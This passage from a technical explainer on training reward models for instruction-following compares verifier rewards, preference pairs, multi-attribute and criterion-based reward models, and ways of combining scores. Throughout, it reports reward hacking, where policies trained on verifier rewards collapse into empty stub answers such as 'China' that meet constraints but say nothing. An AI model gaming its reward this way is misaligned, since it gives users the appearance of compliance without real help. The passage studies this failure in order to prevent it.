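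Peng and colleagues also used the method as a reward, averaging the programs' scores for the hard constraints with QwQ-32B's scores for the soft ones. They started from an earlier stage of Tülu 3 than Pyatkin and colleagues did, before any preference training. The model's strict IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 74.7 when the reward came only from the programs. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment it fell by a third.

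The soft constraints may have helped, since many concern content and style and a stub answer would fail them. But a model without preference training also has much more room to improve on AlpacaEval. A second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 after the same training.

### What each pair teaches

Once every answer has a compliance label and a usefulness rating, the developer can choose pairs based on what they teach the reward model. The four answers about the sky cover most cases, but no two of them are equally useful and differ in compliance. Removing "at 700" from the end of A's comparison with red light creates such a pair. The edited version, A′, has four numbers and almost the same explanation as A.

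| Pair | Which comply | Usefulness | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Both | 3 and 0 | Usefulness counts when compliance is equal |
| B and D | Neither | 4 and 1 | Usefulness still counts when both answers fail |
| A and A′ | A only | 3 and 3 | Compliance counts when usefulness is equal |
| A and B | A only | 3 and 4 | How people trade one against the other |
| C and D | C only | 0 and 1 | Whether the model rewards compliance alone |
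| A and D | A only | 3 and 1 | Very little, since A wins on both |

Pairing A with C most directly targets the failure that verifier rewards produce, because the two answers differ only in their usefulness label. Ordinary models seldom write answers as empty as C, so sampling alone won't produce enough of these pairs. The developer can write empty answers by hand, ask a model for the emptiest answer that still complies, or collect them from a policy trained on verifier rewards.

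A program can't determine the correct label for A against B, so this comparison needs the raters' overall preference. The developer can get more answers like B by giving a model the request without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues generated one answer with the constraints and one without for every training prompt, but they used the pairs to measure likelihood and did not collect preferences.

Pairs of C and D are more useful as a check than as training data, because both answers are nearly worthless and raters may reasonably disagree about them. A model that scores C far above D has probably learned to reward compliance and little else. The developer should keep some of these pairs out of training to test for this.

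Both answers in a pair should come from the same model where possible, so that the reward model can't learn to recognize a stronger model's style instead of the attributes it is meant to score.

### Keeping length out of the label

In a pair like A and C, the better answer is also much longer, and the labels may already favour length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) cites evidence that both people and models tend to favour longer answers, and argues that preference pairs are likely to reflect this.

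*One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from correctness by giving each question three answers. A correct answer averages 171 words, an incorrect one 184, and a padded version of the correct answer 477. Comparing the correct answer with its padded version shows the effect of length, and comparing it with the incorrect answer, which is similar in length, shows the effect of correctness. The same design works for usefulness if the developer adds two answers to the row of digits, a long useless one, such as several hundred words of repeated keywords, and a short one that explains the sky well.

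Length can't simply be removed from the reward, because users sometimes ask for longer and more detailed answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes in its discussion of limitations.

Response-conditioned modelling avoids the difficulty by keeping the answer fixed and changing the prompt. A is 38 words long. It satisfies "Explain why the sky is blue in at most 50 words" but not the same request with a limit of 20. Write x₁ for the prompt that A satisfies and x₂ for the one that it doesn't. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

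P(A fits x₁ better than x₂) = σ(r(x₁, A) − r(x₂, A))

Both sides of the comparison contain the same text, so the model can't predict the label from the answer's length, style or accuracy alone and has to compare the answer with the limit. Minimum lengths reverse the pattern, since A satisfies "at least 30 words" but not "at least 100".

The method extends to any hard constraint. Answer A fits "exactly five numbers" better than "exactly six", and a verifier can produce any number of such labels. These comparisons also put the scores for different versions of a request on one scale, which ordinary preference pairs don't do. But answer A explains the sky equally well under either limit, so the label contains no information about usefulness and should train only the compliance score.

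### Pairs that label themselves

Soft constraints have no verifier, and judging them takes time. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) propose labels that need no judge. They start with 3,000 instructions, have GPT-4o add up to five constraints to each, and split the result into steps, where step k contains the original instruction and the first k constraints. A model answers the prompt at every step.

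Take the request about the sky with "include exactly five numbers" at step 1 and "keep the tone friendly" added at step 2. The answer from step 2 gets the label "friendly" and the answer from step 1 gets the label "not friendly", although nobody has read either. With o(k) for the answer at step k and f for the predicted probability that an answer satisfies constraint c(k), the loss for each step is

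−log f(o(k), c(k)) − log(1 − f(o(k−1), c(k)))

The labels are assumptions. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, an earlier version of the work, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) claim only that the answer written with the constraint is "likely" to satisfy it. The answer written without the constraint may also satisfy it by chance, as a friendly explanation often will.

For example, if a model is friendly 80 per cent of the time when asked and 30 per cent when not, then 20 per cent of the positive labels and 30 per cent of the negative ones are wrong. A reward model that fits these labels as well as possible still ranks the answers correctly, scoring a friendly one 0.73 (0.8 / 1.1) and an unfriendly one 0.22 (0.2 / 0.9). With rates of 90 and 75 per cent, the scores would be closer, at 0.55 and 0.29. The method therefore works best for constraints that models rarely meet unless asked.

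Ren and colleagues tested the assumption by having three students rank 50 groups of five answers. The students' ranking agreed closely with the order of the steps. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings where 100 is perfect, was 94. That supports the ordering but doesn't show how many labels were wrong. When Ren and colleagues replaced the assumed labels with manual ones, the reward model's accuracy didn't improve significantly.

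Their reward model has 7 billion parameters and judges one constraint at a time. They compared it with QwQ-32B, used as a judge, and with a model of the same size as theirs trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They first tested all three on ranking groups of five answers, then used each to provide rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Before this training, the reasoning model scored 41.7 on FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints.

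| Source of the soft-constraint score | Agreement with human rankings (tau) | Seconds per group | FollowBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels, one constraint at a time | 61.2 | 0.3 | 49.1 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 48.8 | 0.4 | 39.4 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 74.8 | 37.1 | 51.1 |

The large judge agrees better with people than the small model does. But it takes over 100 times as long and produces a policy only two points better, so the small model is a good choice for judging compliance.

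Automatic pairs give no evidence about usefulness, because the label depends only on whether the prompt contained the constraint. Even an empty answer to the prompt with the constraint would be labeled positive. But the policies that Ren and colleagues trained show no sign of a collapse in usefulness. On WritingBench, a test of general writing, seven of the eight improved slightly and one fell from 7.6 to 7.1. Their training also rewarded correct answers to about 6,400 mathematics and science questions. The FollowBench comparison measures only compliance.

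The DPO pairs that Pyatkin and colleagues built have the same limitation. Verifiers checked every answer, but each pair only contrasts a fully compliant answer with one that isn't. The four answers about the sky would give A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D, and in two of these pairs the row of digits beats a more useful answer. The method never pairs A with C or B with D, because the answers in each of those pairs have the same compliance label, so it leaves out the pairs that isolate usefulness.

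The answers are still worth keeping. If raters or a judge score each one for usefulness, the developer can use the verifier's result as the compliance score and form the missing pairs.

### Putting content into the constraints

Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs take another approach with LIFT, a test set and training set that express part of each request as a list of constraints. Each task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to individual sections. In one example, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must trace the tournament's origins, discuss its importance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program checks the language and the number of times the word appears, and a language model judges the other two constraints.

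An automated pipeline builds the tasks. It takes 4,000 topics from a Wikipedia list of important articles, draws a random skeleton of headings for each, and has Qwen2.5-32B turn the skeleton into an outline. Separate generators then propose constraints of each type, and a sampler chooses among them. This produced 784 test tasks (LIFT-Bench) and 34,258 training tasks (LIFT-Train). The pipeline doesn't check a task's constraints against one another, which Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For example, the history section must be in German and use an English word three times, which a German text has little reason to do.

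For tasks with an outline, the score is

score = 0.1 × (share of structure constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints met)

Goldstein and colleagues label the second group "content" and say that a document with correct formatting but nothing meaningful in it scores close to zero. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because the group also includes checks on keyword counts, capital letters and the choice of language. In a task without an outline, with three of these checks and three content requirements, an empty answer that passed all three checks would earn 0.5. It would still score lower than a full answer that passed most of the checks and met most of the content requirements. A verifier reward doesn't ensure that the full answer scores higher.

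The judge, Gemma-4-31B, is given one requirement and only the section it applies to. On 305 cases labelled by people, it reached an F1 of 0.73, averaged over the two verdicts. It rejected only 6 of 227 satisfactory texts but accepted 45 of 78 unsatisfactory ones. When it was given the full prompt and the whole document, its F1 was 0.54 and it accepted nearly everything. Developers who use a model to label soft constraints can easily improve its labels by showing it only the relevant passage.

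### What happened when LIFT became the reward

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on LIFT-Train and, separately, on Pyatkin and colleagues' data, which they collectively call IFTrain. With IFTrain, the median length of the policy's answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, while the reward reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. With LIFT-Train, it stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

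Some of the IFTrain answers are as empty as C. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, and the policy answered "China". By step 180, 28.5 per cent of the policy's answers had fewer than 30 words but earned at least 0.8 of the maximum reward, and by step 390 the share was 38 per cent. No answer under LIFT-Train was both that short and that highly rewarded. A developer could use a policy like the IFTrain one to produce stubs for pairs like A and C.

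The table gives scores out of 100 at step 180.

| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each policy improved most on the tests that resemble its own training data. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither training set, LIFT-Train leads by 2.7 and 1.1 points. These differences are small and come from one base model. Some of the gain of about 40 points on LIFT-Bench may also come from the policy learning the judge's habits, because the same judge and formula produced both the reward and the test score.

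LIFT-Train's prompts are requests for documents, so we would expect longer answers whatever the reward. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues trained on only the tasks without outlines, whose prompts look like IFEval's, and the answers again did not collapse. They caution that their prompts still differ in subject, since they are drafting tasks on encyclopedia topics. They say IFTrain's requests come from WildChat, while Pyatkin and colleagues name the Tülu 3 data as the source, but the subjects differ either way.

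The rewards differ in form as well as content. In the IFTrain run, an answer earned 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, while LIFT gives partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward favours stubs, because a full explanation that misses one of five constraints earns almost nothing. The length results are good evidence that LIFT's design as a whole prevents the collapse, but they don't isolate the effect of the content requirements. A cleaner experiment would use the same prompts and the same form of reward, and train with and without those requirements.

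Goldstein and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on different mixtures of LIFT-Train.

| Training tasks | Score on tasks with outlines | Score on tasks without outlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 60.4 |
| Only tasks with outlines | – | 80.5 |
| Only tasks without outlines | 79.8 | – |
| Both | 91.9 | 89.6 |

Training on one type of task improved results on the other, but less than training on a mix of both did. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

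Prompts without outlines were also harder for most of the 17 released models that Goldstein and colleagues tested, even though they have far fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 96 on tasks with outlines and 71 on those without, and Kimi K3 averaged 95 and 84. Weaker models also did worse on a section when other sections had more constraints. Each increase in the density of those constraints lowered GPT-5 nano's score on the section by about 5.5 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for Kimi K3. For a developer collecting pairs, constraints that apply to the whole answer should therefore separate strong models better than a longer list spread over several sections.

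LIFT's content requirements, like a rubric, can leave out something that matters. A document could include every required point and still be too long for a reader who wanted a brief introduction. Training on LIFT reduces the reward for empty answers, but a reward model still needs a separate usefulness rating to penalize a document like that.

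## Training a reward model on several attributes

Developers can train several kinds of reward model on labelled answers. Ratings suit a model that predicts a score for each attribute, while preferences suit one that predicts which answer people would choose. Some of these models score instruction-following and usefulness separately, and others combine them into one score.

### One output per attribute

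To train a reward model on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added a linear layer to the end of a language model. After the language model has processed a prompt and an answer, its last layer holds a list of several thousand numbers, called a representation. The added layer multiplies these numbers by weights and sums the results, with a separate set of weights for each of the five attributes. The loss for one answer is the squared error, added up over the attributes:

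loss = Σ (predicted rating − raters' rating)²

Regression needs ratings of individual answers but doesn't need answers to be paired. If an answer has no rating for some attribute, the developer can leave that attribute's term out of the loss. If usefulness runs from 0 to 4 and compliance from 0 to 1, the largest possible squared error adds 16 to the loss for usefulness but only 1 for compliance, so training would mostly improve the usefulness output. Dividing the usefulness ratings by 4 fixes this.

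On RewardBench, a 340-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 92.0 per cent, 3.2 points above the 70-billion-parameter one.

The predictions also keep the meaning of the rating scale, so an answer with a predicted rating of 4 should be better than one with a predicted rating of 2, even if the answers are to different prompts. This lets a developer use a regression model to discard every answer below a fixed score, which isn't possible with Bradley–Terry scores.

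### One update for answers A and C

To see why the usefulness output matters, suppose the representation of an answer to the prompt about the sky has only two numbers. The first, form, is +1 if the answer contains exactly five numbers and −1 otherwise. The second, content, is +1 if the answer explains why the sky is blue and −1 otherwise. Answer A, the explanation with five numbers, is (+1, +1), and answer C, the row of digits, is (+1, −1).

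The two outputs are

compliance = 0.5 + u₁ × form + u₂ × content

usefulness = 1.5 + v₁ × form + v₂ × content

All four weights start at 0, so the model first gives A and C the same scores. Both answers have a compliance label of 1, but the usefulness rating is 3 for A and 0 for C. The gradient of the squared error for each weight is 2 × (prediction − label) × the value that the weight multiplies, which is either form or content.

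| Weight | Gradient from A | Gradient from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, form (u₁) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Compliance, content (u₂) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Usefulness, form (v₁) | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Usefulness, content (v₂) | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, u₁ rises to 0.2 and v₂ to 0.6, while the other two weights stay at 0. The compliance prediction is now 0.7 for both answers, so it still doesn't distinguish them. The usefulness prediction is 2.1 for A and 0.9 for C.

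The next update also changes the representation, because training adjusts the whole network, not just the last layer. The gradient of the usefulness loss with respect to the content number is 2 × (2.1 − 3) × 0.6, or −1.08, for A and +1.08 for C. Training therefore raises A's content number and lowers C's, which makes an explanation easier to distinguish from a row of digits. The compliance output does not affect this change, because its content weight is still 0.

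If a real dataset had too few pairs like A and C, the compliance output could come to depend partly on content. The usefulness output affects the policy only if the final reward includes it.

### One score for overall preference

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(d), where d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other.

The HelpSteer2-Preference raters also recorded how strong each preference was, and Wang and colleagues tested two ways to use this. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

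margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss requires a larger gap in scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. Suppose the raters found one answer much better and the model scores it higher by 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13, so the margin loss penalizes a correct prediction heavily. If the model instead scores the worse answer higher by 3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss 6.00.

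Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to labelling errors, because raters make fewer mistakes about strong preferences than about slight ones. But the loss also gives extra weight to whatever the guidelines count as a big difference. Raters were told to choose "much better" if one answer followed all the instructions and the other did not, and "slightly better" only if the answers were equal in correctness and instruction-following. A broken constraint could therefore count three times as much as a small difference in clarity.

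### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Earlier comparisons of training on ratings and training on preferences used different prompts and answers for each method, so nobody could tell whether the method or the data had made the difference. HelpSteer2 has ratings and preferences for the same answers, and Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct separately on each. The two training sets don't match exactly, because removing ties and disputed pairs left 6,766 preference pairs from about 10,000 prompts.

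The table gives RewardBench scores. The Chat-Hard category asks the model to tell a great answer from a merely good one.

| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
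| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch are practically equal, since a benchmark of 2,985 tests has a sampling error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less than using all the information in the labels, including the strength of preferences.

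Training a model to predict helpfulness and then on preferences with the scaled loss worked better than either method alone. The researchers then extrapolated by extending the change in the network's weights during preference training by a factor of 1.52, which they found by search.

The order of training matters. Training on preferences first and regression second gave a score of only 92.2, probably because Bradley–Terry scores can be as low as −35, a very poor starting point for predicting ratings from 0 to 4. The separate preference labels also matter. When Wang and colleagues made pairs from the helpfulness ratings instead, the second round of training gave 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from.

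These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Wang and colleagues picked the best of several saved versions of each model by its RewardBench score. For the five-attribute model, they also searched for the attribute weights that did best on the same benchmark. That model still scored 0.6 points lower than the one trained on helpfulness alone. They suggest that the attributes may conflict, and that a single output avoids the need to choose weights. A single output suits a developer who wants only an overall score. But a developer can't tell from a helpfulness score whether a low-scoring answer broke a constraint or failed to explain anything, so separate outputs are worth a small loss in accuracy.

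Preference training also loses the fixed scale. The best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and an answer with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering data and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

### Training both at once

Zhang and colleagues train both kinds of output together in a design they call SMORM, the joint single and multi-objective reward model. A shared language model produces the representation. One linear output gives an overall score s, and others predict the attribute ratings. The loss is the sum of the two losses:

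loss = −log σ(s(preferred answer) − s(other answer)) + Σ (predicted rating − rating)²

The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets, which helps because pairs are much easier to collect. When the model is in use, the reward can be the overall score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of those two.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts of the loss improve each other because they train the same representation. Ratings train it to encode several kinds of quality, as the usefulness ratings did for A and C, so the overall score uses more information and is harder to exploit. Preference pairs are plentiful, so they improve the representation for the attribute outputs even if few answers have ratings.

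The table compares RewardBench scores after separate and joint training. The 40,000 or 400,000 pairs come from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of preferences.

| Model and data | Overall score, separate → joint | Average of attributes, separate → joint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 |
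| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 |

Joint training helped in all eight comparisons, but the joint models also learned from more data, since each separate model received only one of the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by turning the ratings themselves into preference pairs, so joint training added no new labels. The attribute average of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. These scores are close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so the experiment supports the idea that joint training helps but doesn't show how much a good reward model would gain.

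### What the proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues also offer two theorems. According to one, joint training lowers the expected error of both the overall score and the attribute scores. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the network's weights. A second set of labels can only add information, so the weights vary less from one sample of data to another, and the predictions have smaller errors.

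The proof applies to very large datasets and assumes that the same shared parameters are right for both tasks. If the network is too small to fit both, or the two sets of labels push its parameters toward different values, the second set can add a systematic error that the proof leaves out. The experiments show some sign of this. Compared with separate training, the overall score was slightly less accurate when the attribute loss had 10 times its normal weight, and the attribute scores were slightly less accurate when it had a hundredth of its normal weight.

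The other theorem guarantees that a high overall score implies a certain level of attribute quality:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

Here c and ε are constants. The proof assumes that the representation is bounded and varies in every direction, that training has found the best fit for every output, and that the attribute scores, taken together, don't correlate negatively with overall preference. It also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error. The justification given is that this leaves the direction of the best weights unchanged, but that isn't true for every distribution of data.

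The assumption about correlation is reasonable for attributes like helpfulness and correctness, but less reassuring for compliance. Suppose usefulness has a covariance of +0.3 with overall preference, and compliance has a covariance of −0.1 because the constraints are hard and raters care more about content. The sum is positive, so the assumption holds even though answers with higher overall scores tend to comply less.

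Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average. If both attributes run from 0 to 1, the row of digits has a compliance of 1 and a usefulness of 0, so a guaranteed average of 0.5 would not rule it out. The guarantee also sets only a minimum, so a response with a higher overall score can have a lower attribute average. With c at 0.5 and ε at 1, overall scores of 4 and 2 guarantee attribute averages of at least 1 and 0, but the actual averages could be 1 and 3.

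### Prompts unlike the training data

Developers often train a policy on prompts that the reward model never saw. Zhang and colleagues tested this setting by training reward models on 80,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset and ratings from HelpSteer2, then using them to score a policy's answers to prompts from Unified-Feedback. They measured true quality with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Unified-Feedback. They trained the policy, Gemma 2B, using PPO with no penalty on drift, and also tried best-of-N selection with up to 405 answers per prompt.

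With reward models based on Gemma 2B, SMORM outperformed two earlier methods of preventing reward hacking, GRM and ODIN. GRM also trains the reward model to generate text, and ODIN has separate outputs for quality and length. SMORM's true score rose under both PPO and best-of-N selection, and finished highest in both tests. GRM's rose under PPO but fell under heavy best-of-N selection, while ODIN's fell under PPO and rose a little under selection. ODIN's results suggest that separating length from quality isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

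Averaging the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models worked better than GRM or ODIN. But under best-of-N selection, the average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was so weak. Including an inaccurate attribute score can therefore make the reward worse.

The benefit was less clear when Zhang and colleagues used a stronger reward model, Mistral 7B. Neither the ordinary preference model nor GRM showed obvious reward hacking on the new prompts, although SMORM still performed better than both.

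During training on the new prompts with the ordinary preference model as the reward, the answers' scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM's overall score as the reward, all five rose. These measurements aren't independent, because they came from SMORM's own attribute outputs, but the separate reward model gave the same result about which policy had improved.

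This is some of the most direct evidence that attribute ratings can make a learned reward harder to exploit. But none of the five attributes was compliance, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen with constraints that are hard to meet.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM is a reward model from 2024 with 19 attribute outputs. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how its developers trained it in two stages. They ran a language model over the rated answers, saved the representations, and fitted the attribute outputs by ordinary linear regression, which needs only a standard processor. They then trained a small network, called a gating network, to set the attribute weights for each prompt. With g for these weights, the reward is

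reward = Σ g(prompt) × predicted rating(prompt, answer)

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the gating network learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the language model and the attribute outputs stay fixed. The loss includes a scaling factor that starts at 100. It needs such a factor because ArmoRM's scores for two answers typically differ by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the tests reported in *reward-lens* (2026). Without scaling, a difference of 0.05 would mean a predicted preference of only 51 per cent, but multiplying it by 100 gives 99 per cent.

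ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scored 90.8 on the main categories of RewardBench, 2 points above the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Zhang and colleagues put its training data at 585,400 rated samples, plus about a million for the gating network. They report that an 8-billion-parameter SMORM with its own gating network matched ArmoRM using 20,000 rated samples and 80,000 pairs.

Because the language model stays fixed, ArmoRM's attribute outputs can use only what the representation already contains. If the content number in the example above were missing, regression couldn't add it. The gating network also takes only the prompt as input, so it applies the same weights to every answer to that prompt. It can learn that compliance matters more when software will process the answer, but it can't lower the weight of compliance just for an empty answer.

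### Criteria given in words

A model with fixed outputs can score only the attributes its developers chose before training. Other models take the criterion as input, so the same model could judge whether an answer contains exactly five numbers and, separately, whether it explains why the sky is blue. Ren and colleagues trained a small model that works this way, judging one constraint at a time.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, extend the idea to general qualities. The training data consist of a prompt, an answer, a criterion and a yes/no label, and the loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. The reward is

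reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is 2.20. At equal probabilities it is 0.

No suitable dataset existed, so Wang and colleagues made one from people's written comments on 40,821 pairs of answers. A language model, DeepSeek V3, extracted criteria from each comment, decided whether the answer met them, and quoted the words that supported its decision. The researchers dropped criteria whose quotations didn't match the comment or that the answer only partly met. They then kept only criteria that all the people commenting on an answer had mentioned in similar terms. This reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. Three people checked 126 samples, and the majority agreed with the extracted criterion and label 88.9 per cent of the time.

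They compared a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a model can recognize the more correct answer. PrincipleBench, which they built, has 487 pairs in which three people agreed that only one answer met a given criterion.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
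| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Criterion suited to each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Same model, always given the accuracy criterion | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Reasoning model, criterion suited to each category | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The criterion model had an advantage because the researchers gave it a suitable criterion for each category, which the Bradley–Terry model could not use. When they used accuracy as the criterion for every category, its lead on JudgeBench fell from 7.4 points to 2.0. The comparison is still fair for a developer who knows which criterion to use, as developers usually do when the constraints are stated.

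The criterion model also seems less biased towards detailed answers. On the RM-Bench tests where the better answer is concise and the worse one is detailed, it scored 80.5 and the Bradley–Terry model scored 64.2. When the better answer was the detailed one, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, with 89.2 against 85.5.

The PrincipleBench criterion closest to compliance is whether an answer meets all the prompt's requirements. The criterion model scored 90.0 on it and the Bradley–Terry model 90.7, so Wang and colleagues have no evidence that their method judges compliance better. The version that writes out its reasoning before it decides scored only 84.0, and it takes more than 10 seconds per task, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the version without reasoning.

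They then used the reasoning version to train a policy, Qwen3-32B, with GRPO. For each prompt, the reasoning version scored the policy's answers on one criterion, which came from the training data and was hidden from the policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the reward came from the Bradley–Terry model. The reasoning version used criteria and reasoned before scoring, while the Bradley–Terry model did neither, so the experiment doesn't show which of these two differences helped.

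### Whether the outputs measure different things

Outputs named "compliance" and "usefulness" may both reflect the same general impression of quality, especially if their labels are correlated. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so a correctness output could rescale the helpfulness prediction and still account for 89 per cent of the variation in correctness ratings. Distinguishing the two attributes can improve the fit only on the remaining 11 per cent, some of which is noise. With a correlation of 0.25, rescaling would account for only 6 per cent. The regression loss therefore separates the outputs only to the extent that the labels differ.

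A Bradley–Terry model doesn't make this separation because it learns only one overall score. Joint training could make the problem worse, because the overall preference shapes the representation that every attribute output uses, but in Zhang and colleagues' results it separated style from quality. They looked at pairs in which both answers had the same style but one was more accurate. In the pairs that the separately trained attribute model ranked correctly, its complexity output was 0.43 higher for the more accurate answer, about the same as the gap in its helpfulness output (0.41). After joint training, the helpfulness gap was 0.73 and the complexity gap was −0.01, so the complexity output had apparently stopped responding to quality. Correctness still moved with helpfulness, with a gap of 0.71, so joint training didn't clearly separate those two kinds of quality.

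ArmoRM's fixed representation prevents one attribute's labels from changing another attribute's scores, but correlated labels still lead to similar scores. If the scores are nearly the same, the gating network's weights make little difference to the final score.

*RLBFF* deals with the problem partly by deleting every criterion called "helpfulness", because it described overall quality rather than a particular property. Changing the criterion also lowered its model's score on JudgeBench. This shows that the model uses the criterion, since a model that ignored it would have scored the same. PrincipleBench is a limited test of whether a model separates the criterion from overall quality. A Bradley–Terry model, which never sees the criterion, picks the right answer in 89.5 per cent of the pairs, so the answer that meets the criterion is usually better overall too. A stricter test needs pairs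 like B and C, where the more useful answer breaks the constraint.

For compliance and usefulness, a developer could combine parts of these designs on a shared language model. Verifiers can score the hard constraints, so the model needs to learn only three things: a usefulness rating, a yes/no judgement on each soft constraint given in words, and an overall preference. With usefulness u on a scale from 0 to 1, p for the predicted probability that the answer meets the constraint, and c for the compliance label (1 or 0), the loss is

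loss = (predicted u − u)² − c × log p − (1 − c) × log(1 − p) − log σ(d)

Each term applies only to data with the relevant label, so the ratings, constraint labels and preferences can come from different answers. None of the experiments above tested this exact combination. The terms' weights would need testing too, since Zhang and colleagues found that too much weight on one part of the loss makes the other less accurate.

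## Combining the attribute scores into one reward

GRPO and similar algorithms need one number per answer, so a reward model that scores compliance and usefulness separately needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the scores into a single reward. The rule determines how much usefulness a policy can lose while gaining compliance and still get a higher reward.

The table below applies four rules to the answers about the sky, assuming the reward model predicts the labels exactly. A is the explanation with five numbers, B is the fuller explanation with eight, C is the row of five digits, and D is the vague sentence. Compliance, c, is 0 or 1, and u is the usefulness rating divided by 4.

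| Rule | Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (c + u) / 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Gate | 1 if c = 1 and u ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus or penalty | If c = 1, then 2 if u ≥ 0.5 and 0.5 if not; otherwise 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional compliance | (c + u) / 2 if u ≥ 0.5, otherwise u / 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

All four rules put A first. They differ mainly in how they treat B and C.

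### Weighted sums

With averaging, the useless C ties with the excellent B. GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.41, D one of −1.41, and B and C both 0, so training on this group doesn't discourage the row of digits.

Unequal weights break the tie between B and C. If compliance has weight w and usefulness has weight 1 − w, B scores above C when w is below 0.5, and A scores above B when w is above 0.2. With w = 0.3, A scores 0.825, B 0.7, C 0.3 and D 0.175.

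But the reader who wanted to understand the sky ranked the answers A, B, D, C, and no weighted sum can reproduce that order. Ranking D above C requires w to be below 0.2, and ranking A above B requires it to be above 0.2. A sum adds the same amount for compliance whatever else the answer contains, whereas this reader valued the five numbers only in a good explanation.

The mistake about C and D matters most early in training or on hard prompts. If a policy can't yet write anything like A or B, its groups contain mostly answers like C and D, and the sum reinforces the digits.

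### A gate that requires both

The gate gives both B and C zero reward, so it treats an excellent explanation with too many numbers the same as a vague sentence. It also ignores differences above the threshold. An answer with a usefulness of 2 gets the same reward as one with a 4, so training doesn't push the policy from 2 toward 4.

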